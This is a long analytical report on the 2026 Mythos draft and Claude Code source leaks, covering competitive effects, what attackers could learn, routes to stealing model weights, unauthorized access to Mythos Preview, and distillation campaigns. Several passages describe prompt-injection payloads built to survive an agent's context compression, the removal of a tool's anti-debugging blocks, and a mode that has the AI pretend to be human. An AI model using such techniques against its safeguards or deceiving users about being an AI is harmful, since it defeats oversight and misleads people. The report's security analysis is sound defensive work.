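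It is hard to say how decisive competition between frontier labs is. Labs release new models every few weeks and the lead changes hands, so launching first usually gives only a temporary advantage. This suggests competition is not very decisive, in which case a leak of capability information could even reduce risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as many new AI models are. A lab might also believe that a sufficiently advanced model would speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up, and it would then behave as though the race were decisive even if it isn't.

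Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with examples from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it too led the United States to speed up. Because these cases were selected to illustrate the model, they don't test it independently.

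Rivals who read the Mythos draft saw a claim of a large lead but little evidence of its size. The United States was in some ways in the same position in 1957, when Khrushchev claimed a lead. Anthropic's claim was more credible than his because the company confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change", but rivals had to wait for the launch to see detailed results.

Other models cover how hostile the competitors are and how many there are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also about states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. If so, the number of labs may matter more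 for safety than whether one of them knows another's launch plan.

The models above deal with how fast or how carefully firms compete, while *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when they would stop. In its model, two firms advance a technology, the risk of disaster continues until both have stopped, and neither can restart. The firms will not race forever if each immediately sees the other stop, but they may if the news arrives very slowly, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice and follow. However, faster news also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Fudenberg and Koh's work, that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

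Rivals learned from the leaked Mythos draft that Anthropic had a stronger model and planned to hold it back from general release. They could have responded with similar restraint or treated Anthropic's caution as an opportunity.

Ding's model gives another reason to think a leak is worse than an announcement. In the model, a warning leads defenders to fix dangerous flaws but may also lead rivals to speed up. If a lab gains nothing from the warning except a lower risk of accidents, it will warn only when the benefit from the fixes outweighs the danger from faster rivals. A leak happens without the lab weighing these effects, so it might do more harm than good. In March, rivals learned about Mythos twelve days before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme to help defenders fix vulnerable software. The leak gave defenders some warning too, but the programme's help was not yet available.

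### What happened after March 26

The clearest reaction came from investors. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply on March 27. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* reports that Bloomberg linked the fall to Fortune's story about the draft. A fund that tracks the sector closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful AI model*.

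But official announcements had similar effects. Shares fell in February after Anthropic announced a tool that scans code for security flaws (B2B News, *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears*, 2026), and again after the Mythos launch in April (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*). The table compares one day's falls after each event, though the March figures are from partway through the trading day.

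| Company | February: code scanner announced | March: Mythos draft leaked | April: Mythos launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 10% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Zscaler | Nearly 10% | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

The losses did not last. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked 13 cybersecurity companies from the start of the year. As a group, they were down 25.6% at one point in April but up 64.4% by November 2, compared with a 10% gain for the S&P 500. Privette thinks investors misread the news, because finding flaws is only part of security work and AI companies ended up increasing demand for security. Privette also cautions that the timing of these movements does not prove what caused them.

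The falls on March 27 suggest that the draft was news to investors. They are weak evidence that it was news to other AI labs, which follow Anthropic more closely and employ people who can guess what it is training. The falls provide no evidence that anyone reduced safety testing.

There is little public evidence of how rivals responded. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity shortly after Anthropic's April announcement. But the programme had been running since February, and expanding access for defenders is different from rushing out a more capable model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", which suggests that at least one rival discounted the warning, or wanted others to. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule,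 and the effect of the leak is even harder to assess.

There is no sign that the leak pushed Anthropic into a wider release. On April 7, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and hoped to offer models of its class at scale once new safeguards were ready. This closely matched the cautious plan in the leaked draft. Anthropic may have announced the model earlier because the news was already out, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

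The effect of the leak is almost impossible to isolate because the official launch followed only twelve days later, on April 7. Any model a rival released in that time had probably been scheduled before the leak, and a rival that changed its plans after April 7 could have been responding to the launch, which included far more information. The Claude Code leak on March 31 also gave competitors another event to react to.

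The leak could have done only limited harm through competition, because Anthropic was going to announce the model anyway and rivals gained at most a few weeks to respond. A plan that leaked six months before launch could have a much larger effect, because it would give rivals time to change their training schedules.

To find out whether a rival sped up, Ding suggests comparing the dates of its actions with the computing and deployment schedules it already had. Labs keep those schedules secret.

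## What leaked source code is worth to competitors and attackers

Rivals could use the Mythos draft only until Anthropic announced the model, but anyone who saved the Claude Code source can still study it. The Hacker News called the source a blueprint for developers and competitors, while the industry newsletter Latent Space judged the leak "not particularly damaging" to Anthropic. Which assessment is more accurate depends on how much the harness contributes to Claude Code's performance and how much of it was secret before the leak.

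### What makes a technique worth stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three classes. Training-time insights include model architectures and methods of cleaning data. Post-training insights, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), improve an existing model. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains it to give the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights, such as harnesses, make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use.

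Better techniques can save a lab a great deal of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose techniques were a year out of date would have needed almost three times as much computing power for the same result. But the estimate covers training and stops in 2023, so it is a poor guide to what a harness was worth in 2026.

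A rival that learned of RLHF before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained afterwards, but it would still have had to train them. A harness works with a model that somebody has already trained, so it takes far less money and skill to use than a training method does.

That low cost is also why harnesses might matter for safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use post-training and inference insights to get more out of publicly available models. A leaked harness could therefore make models more dangerous even if no weights leak, but only if it makes them much more capable.

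The first four properties in the table affect how exposed an insight is, and the last two affect how much a thief would gain from it.

| Property | Why it matters | The Claude Code source |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | People can memorise or describe a small idea | About 512,000 lines, though many of the ideas fit in a paragraph |
| Access | Each person who needs the insight is another possible route out | Anthropic's developers had the readable version, and every user had a compressed one |
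| Medium and location | These determine which methods of theft could work | Anthropic's own systems, and an npm package on users' computers |
| Observability | Outsiders may be able to work out the insight from the product | High for released features, low for comments and plans |
| Transferability | An insight that works with many models is worth more | Works with other companies' models, but the benefit varies |
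| Shelf life | Rivals may soon discover or surpass the insight | Probably weeks or months for most features |

The code's size would normally have protected it, because nobody can memorise half a million lines, but Anthropic had put the whole program in a public package. Smaller ideas lack that protection. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an insight as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

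### What readers found in the code

Much of the early interest was in how Claude Code remembers things. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long programming session produces far more than that. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the tool keeps a short index that is always in the window and points to separate files of notes. The model opens those files only when it needs them. It can also search saved transcripts without loading them in full. This leaves room in the window and makes it less likely that old notes will contradict the current state of a file.

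When a conversation nears the limit, Claude Code compresses it. *Inside Claude Code* describes three stages. The tool first shortens old output from other programs, then writes a structured summary of the session, and finally compresses the whole conversation and adds back the files and plans in current use. Other readers counted four or five stages, presumably because they divided the process differently.

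In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the leaked source to study the tool's design. They found a simple loop at its core that calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output, and repeats. Most of the code surrounds this loop, including a permission system with seven modes, a classifier used to help identify safe actions, and a way to delegate work to copies of the model.

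*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the same source with ten other coding harnesses. One technique it highlights is deferred loading. Describing all 43 of Claude Code's tools to the model takes up a lot of space, so the harness leaves out some descriptions until the model searches for them, which shortens the initial prompt by about 40%. The harness also runs several tools at once if they only read files, but runs tools that change files one at a time.

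Besides KAIROS, the background agent, the unreleased features included autoDream, a related process that would merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions. Ultraplan would send demanding tasks to Anthropic's servers, and Buddy was a character that would comment on the user's work. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* quotes a note telling programmers to delete a section "when we launch numbat", which revealed the name of another unreleased model. Axios considered this roadmap the new part of the leak because it showed Anthropic working towards longer autonomous tasks, deeper memory and cooperation between agents.

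Some of the findings interested users more than competitors. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that searches prompts for insults and phrases such as "this sucks", then apparently logs that the user was frustrated. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the source, said this did not change the model's answers and only helped Anthropic see whether a new release was annoying people. Kim was more critical of Undercover Mode, which users cannot force off and which also removes mentions of Claude Code from public contributions. Kim accepted hiding internal code names but objected to having the AI "actively pretend to be human".

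### How much a harness adds

Some of Claude Code's capabilities come from the harness, as Nolan reported. If the harness makes a large difference, the same model should do noticeably better in Claude Code than in a freely available alternative.

Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* with seven models and three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is a research tool with a core of about 100 lines that gives the model little more than a command line. The models had to fix real software bugs, and automated tests checked the results. Because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, Liu and Han also repeated runs unchanged to see how much of any difference was chance.

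The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved on the larger of two task sets. The DeepSeek figures are averages of two runs, and the others come from each model's first run.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 83.6 | 93.4 |

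Claude Code beat the 100-line tool by an average of 0.2 percentage points across these models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On a separate set of 45 harder tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed about the same share.

Claude Code did best with Anthropic's own model, Opus 5.5, leading the other two harnesses by about two points. A small advantage is plausible because Anthropic can adjust the model and the harness to suit each other. This would also be the hardest advantage for a competitor to copy, since the competitor would be using a different model. On the harder tasks, however, Opus 5.5 did slightly worse in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses.

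Liu and Han tested versions of Claude Code released months after the leak, and rivals might have caught up by then by copying it. That could help explain the results for OpenCode, but not those for mini-SWE-agent, which still has almost none of Claude Code's features. More likely, current models need little help from a harness to fix a bug.

Other recent comparisons had similar results. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of related requests. None of the three fuller harnesses improved on mini-SWE-agent for any model, and one model did 29 points worse in a fuller harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness.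 However, it compared only three models, and one of them did noticeably worse in one harness.

Some studies have found much larger effects. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of tasks depending on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from a coding harness to a more general one. But these figures compare harnesses that different teams built with different budgets, so they don't show which parts of a harness made the difference. Scores can also depend heavily on how the harness connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

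A bad or badly connected harness can evidently ruin a good model's results. But competitors already had decent harnesses, and the measurements suggest they would gain very little on tasks like these by switching to Claude Code. The warning about small teams amplifying public models also looks less serious for this leak. Liu and Han ran Chinese models in Claude Code using Anthropic's ordinary release, which didn't require the source, and the models gained no consistent advantage from running there.

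However, bug-fixing tests don't measure everything a harness does. The memory system is probably more useful over days of work than on a single bug. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which long-term memory added 5.6 points, more than any other component. Harnesses also affect cost. For one model that Liu and Han tested, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, though for others the gap was under 10%. Much of Claude Code exists to ask permission, recover from errors and make the tool pleasant to use, none of which raises a test score. A competitor could learn from that code and build a better product without a more capable AI.

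### Whether competitors gained

Competitors copied Claude Code in the months after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight harnesses from April and July 2026. In that time, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where users can insert their own commands. OpenHands, an open-source harness, adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its way of dividing a prompt so that the fixed part can be reused. Deferred tool loading spread from one system to three. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a distinctive feature now loses half its competitive value within weeks.

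This copying is weak evidence that the leak helped. Users have to know hook names and plugin formats, so a competitor could have taken them from the product itself. Codex can also now import a user's old Claude Code sessions, but it does so from files that Claude Code leaves on the user's computer. The division of the prompt is a better candidate for something learned from the leak, because it is an internal detail. But the April versions date from after the leak, so the comparison cannot show whether copying sped up. Barbaste and colleagues think OpenAI arrived at the idea of deferred loading independently.

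Competitors could also read much of Claude Code before the March leak. In *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, Zechner (2025) showed how to reformat the compressed program, find the code that blocked debugging tools, and remove it. Zechner went on to create Pi, one of the rival harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, so at least one competitor had reverse-engineered Claude Code months before the leak. The memory design was also partly public. The AI Agent Index's 2025 *Claude Code* page lists the tool as closed source but links to documentation of its layered memory files.

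Rivals had plenty of other code to learn from. OpenAI and Google had published the source of their coding tools, Codex and Gemini CLI. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) analyses 13 open-source coding agents and leaves out Claude Code because its source was not publicly readable. Barbaste and colleagues looked for signs of borrowing in Hermes, another open-source harness, and found code comments crediting OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose, all of which are public.

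Still, companies act as though harness code has some value. In May 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI, whose source code is public, with a closed-source tool. The same month, xAI released a coding tool without publishing its source. The companies may want to keep small advantages to themselves, or just to make their tools harder to clone.

Clones appeared quickly. The Claw Code rewrite began within hours of the leak and moved from Python to Rust, and one copy on GitHub is now about 96% Rust. Its maintainers call it a "clean-room" version, which usually means that the people writing the new program have never seen the original, but Barbaste and colleagues trace Claw Code to the leaked source. The copy carries a disclaimer that the project does not claim to own the original material and is not affiliated with Anthropic.

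A clone like this competes with Anthropic's software but not its models, and may even bring Anthropic business if the clone's users choose Claude. Anthropic's larger loss is control over its code. The Decoder argues that AI has made leaked code harder to contain.

The leak probably saved competitors some time and revealed what Anthropic planned to build next. Knowing those plans might help a company choose its own features. But there is little sign so far that the leak helped anyone build a more capable model or gave them a reason to test models less, so its effect on the race between labs seems to have been small.

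### What attackers could learn

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Engineers now apply this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to software. A large program's security shouldn't depend on hiding its design, because the design is much harder to replace than a stolen password, which a lab can change in minutes.

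Publishing code helps attackers find flaws, but it also helps people who want to fix them, so it doesn't necessarily make the code safer. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under standard assumptions about how people find bugs, the two effects cancel out. In 2011, Guido Schryen compared the published flaws of widely used open and closed programs and found no clear advantage for either.

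A leak is worse for the defender than planned publication. Anthropic's engineers already had the source, so they learned nothing from the leak, and they had no chance to review the code before strangers did. Anthropic could benefit only if outside researchers found flaws and reported them.

The harm the leak could do also varies between parts of Claude Code. Its permission checks ought to work even when an attacker has read them. OpenAI and Google publish the equivalent checks in Codex and Gemini CLI, which at least shows that a company can sell a coding agent without hiding them. Both tools can also use operating system protections to confine the agent, so an attacker who gets past one check still faces another barrier. Claude Code offers similar confinement, but users have to turn it on.

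The decoy tools that Anthropic used against distillation are different because they rely on secrecy, working only if a company recording Claude's answers cannot tell a fake tool from a real one. The Hacker News and other outlets described the trick within days, and anyone recording the traffic could then start filtering for decoys. Of everything known to be in the code, this is the clearest case of a protection that the leak weakened. Anthropic can change the decoys, but rivals now know to look for them.

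Defences that use AI are somewhere in between. Claude Code relies partly on a classifier and on the model's own judgement to reject harmful instructions hidden in a web page or file. Neither has a secret key, and neither is reliable enough to withstand every attack from someone who knows exactly how it works. Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, warned that attackers could study how the tool compresses conversations and write hidden instructions that survive the process. Such an instruction could keep influencing the agent for the rest of a long session. The warning is plausible but hypothetical, and Straiker sells protection against attacks of this kind.

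Researchers had found serious flaws in Claude Code without the leaked source. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026, the month before the leak. The first let a project's settings make Claude Code run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project. The second, which was less severe, could send a user's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker. Anthropic fixed both in versions earlier than the one that leaked.

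A flaw announced after March 31 wasn't necessarily found through the leak. The compressed program has to contain all the instructions that run on a user's computer, so a patient researcher could find any flaw in them without the original source. Readable names and comments make the search quicker, which matters most to attackers with little time or skill. A well-funded intelligence agency could have studied the compressed version anyway.

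The Claude Code leak gave attackers an early look at unreleased features. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic's build process switched off several of these features in the published program, so attackers might otherwise have seen their code only at launch. They couldn't attack a feature that nobody was using yet, but they could prepare. An always-on agent such as KAIROS would be an attractive target because it could act while its user was away. Anthropic could reduce this risk by reviewing or rewriting the code before releasing it.

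### Malware disguised as the code

The best-documented harm to users came from fake repositories that criminals set up after the leak. The security company Zscaler found backdoors, cryptocurrency miners and data-stealing programs in doctored copies, according to The Hacker News. One repository installed Vidar, which steals data, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

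These attacks did not depend on anything in the code. Earlier in March, another security company, Huntress, had found the same two programs in fake installers for OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. The criminals apparently had the malware ready and attached it to whatever people were searching for. Programmers who wanted to see the leaked source were good targets because they were already looking for unofficial downloads and often had valuable passwords on their computers.

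Another apparent attack was probably a false alarm. The leaked source referred to several internal packages that did not exist on npm. Someone building Claude Code from the source might try to install those packages, and an attacker who had registered the names could supply malware instead. A user called "pacifier136" soon registered five of the names with empty packages, and the security researcher Clément Dumas warned that such attacks begin this way. The Hacker News at first attributed the packages to attackers, but later added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names itself to keep attackers from using them.

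## How a leak can bring model theft closer

A flaw in Claude Code may let an attacker into a user's computer, but stealing the models behind the tool is a separate task because they run on Anthropic's servers. Whether the March leaks made that task easier depends partly on what counts as stealing a model. Reporters use the term for three events that give the thief very different things.

### What the thief ends up with

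Someone who copies the weights has the whole model for good, and the lab may never find out.

Someone who uses a restricted model without permission has only a connection to the lab's servers, which the lab can end by cancelling an account or key. The lab may also be able to see from its logs what the intruder asked for. But after losing access, the intruder still has the model's answers, which may include a working attack on some piece of software.

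Distillation leaves the thief with a new model that has some of the original's abilities. The lab can't take that model back, but it doesn't improve when the original does, so a company that relies on distillation has to keep doing it to keep up. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as labs get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

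| Event | What the thief holds | What the lab can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The full model, permanently | Almost nothing | Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in 2023 |
| Using a restricted model without permission | Access until the lab notices, plus any saved answers | Cut off access and study the logs | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Block the accounts that collect answers | Campaigns against Claude, GPT and other models since 2024 |

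Distillation overlaps slightly with copying weights, because every answer a model gives contains a little information about its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have recovered the embedding matrices of some OpenAI models just by sending ordinary requests. An embedding matrix is the table a model uses to turn pieces of text into numbers, and it is a small part of the weights. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks were.

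### The steps in stealing weights

To copy a model's weights from a lab's own servers, a thief has to choose a target, learn how its systems fit together, get into them, reach the weights, and move the file out. The March leaks helped a little with the early steps, but there are no reports that they helped with the later ones.

| Step | What the thief needs | Help from the Mythos draft and nearby files | Help from the Claude Code source |
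|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | To know which lab has a model worth stealing | A finished model, far ahead at hacking | Code names and notes on performance |
| Learn the layout | To know which systems, suppliers and staff are close to the weights | Very little | Addresses of internal databases, names of internal packages |
| Get in | A software flaw, a password or a helper | Details that could make a fake message convincing | The same, and perhaps flaws in the tool |
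| Reach the weights | Permission to open the systems that store them | None known | None known |
| Move the file out | A fast connection or a long time unnoticed | None | None |

The draft would mainly have helped a thief choose a target, since an intelligence agency would want a model with the abilities Anthropic described. But a capable agency would surely have been interested in Anthropic already, and the company made those abilities public on April 7.

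The source code was more useful for learning the layout of the systems. Database addresses and package names help an intruder who is already inside recognise what they find and spend less time searching. However, these details concern the systems around a coding tool. None of the published analyses of the code describes where Anthropic stores its weights or how its staff access them.

An attacker trying to break in can buy a software flaw that nobody else knows about for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the software, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take from RAND's earlier report. Deceiving an employee is often cheaper, and leaked trivia can help. An impostor who knows an unreleased model's code name, or that a particular employee is on parental leave, sounds more like a colleague. Attackers could plausibly use the March material this way, though nobody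 has reported an attempt.

An intruder who gets in usually has only an ordinary user's permissions and needs broader ones. Passwords and keys help far more at this step than source code does. According to Anthropic, neither leak contained passwords or keys. The key that an xAI employee published in 2025 was more dangerous in this respect than half a million lines of Claude Code because it gave access to a system.

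### How long it takes to move a model

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each. A one-terabyte model is therefore eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

| What leaves the lab | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
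|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The code that TeamPCP said it took from Mistral | 5 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 67 minutes |
| The Claude Code source map | 59.8 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |
| A design idea | One sentence | No noticeable time | No noticeable time |

RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where a lab stores its weights. A theft that could finish overnight on a fast connection would take more than a week on a slow one, or more than six weeks for a five-terabyte model, and the thief would have to stay hidden the whole time.

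People can still use a model under a tight limit on outbound data, because its answers are much smaller than its weights. A token is around five bytes of text, so a 10-megabit connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens every second. The limit helps only if somebody is watching for unusual traffic, and it does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

It also doesn't protect ideas. A researcher can explain a new training method over dinner, and no equipment will record it. The leaked Claude Code source was closer to an idea than to a set of weights in this respect, because it takes under a minute to download even on the slow connection.

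### RAND's 44 routes of attack

In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 "attack vectors", or individual techniques for getting at a lab's secrets. Of these, 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on weights and six are new. A real operation would usually combine several. The techniques range from guessing that a lab hasn't installed its software updates to bribery, bugging a room and military takeover.

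The researchers consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security to judge which attackers could use each technique. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 5 for each technique and each grade of attacker.

Several techniques were scored as feasible even for the lone amateurs of OC1. These included exploiting misconfigured systems and exposed credentials, learning secrets from former employees, deceiving current ones, and tampering with software that the lab uses. The report repeats a figure from RAND's earlier work on how common exposed credentials are: about 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes that programmers save to GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

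The ratings cover algorithmic insights, not weights, so they don't show that an amateur can steal a frontier model. Learning secrets from former employees is one of the six techniques that RAND added specifically for insights. A former employee can remember how a lab cleans its data, but not a terabyte of weights. Misconfigured systems and exposed credentials do threaten weights, but only if they give an attacker access to a system that holds the weights or a way to reach one.

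Twenty experts are also a small group, and they were estimating what attackers could do rather than counting past attacks. The workshop participants repeatedly ranked human intelligence, which covers everything from bribery to friendly questions at a conference, above other threats. Leaked documents can help a spy work out whom to befriend and what to ask about.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

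In April 2026, a small group with no known government backing gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was guarding most publicly. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 and offered it only to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. The group, a handful of people in a private online forum, gained access the same day and was still using the model regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

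Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also showed Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The access was therefore probably genuine, but much of what is known about how the group got it and what the group did comes from the one unnamed person.

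The group hunts for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search GitHub and other websites for details that companies have left unprotected. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that members made an educated guess about Mythos's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew the format from a recent breach of Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models.

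The person who spoke to Bloomberg also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, through contract work for another company. This permission probably mattered more than the guess, because knowing a model's address doesn't normally let anyone use it. A well-designed system would have blocked a contractor who had no work-related need for Mythos, even one with the correct address.

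The group reportedly avoided asking about cybersecurity and had the model do harmless tasks such as building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own core systems.

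More came out in August, when Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The report covers an incident that began with an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, whose workers rate and correct AI answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. This may well be the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month and the model match. If so, the group needed a software flaw as well as a good guess.

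Nobody has suggested that the group took the weights. Thirty-five House members from both parties wrote in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that the incident was "not model-weight theft", but that restricted models become targets soon after their capabilities are known. They expected China and other adversaries to try to obtain or copy similar systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026) that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". This argument is convincing. Lindner also thought that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, though a state agency would certainly have had the means to try the same route.

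There is no evidence that either March leak helped the group get in. The draft revealed the name Claude Mythos twelve days early, and a group that searches for unprotected files would have been especially interested in it. But Anthropic published the name on the day the group got in, so the group could have learned it without the leak. None of the reports mentions the Claude Code source.

The case does support the broader claim that small disclosures can help an intruder. A naming format is a very minor secret, but it seems to have supplied missing information to someone who already had part of what they needed. The format reportedly came from a breach at a supplier, so Anthropic could have been exposed in this way even if it had prevented both March leaks.

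### Thefts by insiders

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, did not need a leak because he already had access to the roughly 2,000 pages he copied. He had finished copying them to his personal cloud account by April 2023, and he downloaded them to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before resigning. As plain text, the pages come to about six megabytes, which would take around five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second, so a limit on data speed would not have caught him.

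The case looks less like espionage than it did after the jury's verdict in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all economic espionage charges. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

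The US government still treats the case as serious. On October 19 it sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and four entities belonging to the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

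Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is worrying for anyone trying to protect a lab, because even a disorganised thief spent about a year taking plans for AI supercomputers from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. He then had the plans for months before he left.

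Public cases of stolen weights are much rarer. When LLaMA leaked, approved researchers already had copies, so nobody had to break into Meta or get a large file past its defences. The closest case in 2026 may be the theft from Mistral, which involved code, not weights. No outsider is publicly known to have copied the weights of a leading closed model from the lab's own servers. But a theft by an intelligence agency might stay secret, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

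### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation has happened far more often, if the labs and the US government are right. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

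Anthropic's numbers work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a simple limit on each account would have achieved little. Network limits don't help either. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million of them would come to around 80 gigabytes of text, less than a tenth the size of a one-terabyte model, and all of it would have left as ordinary answers to customers.

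On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop reported. They said the campaigns had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also described which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

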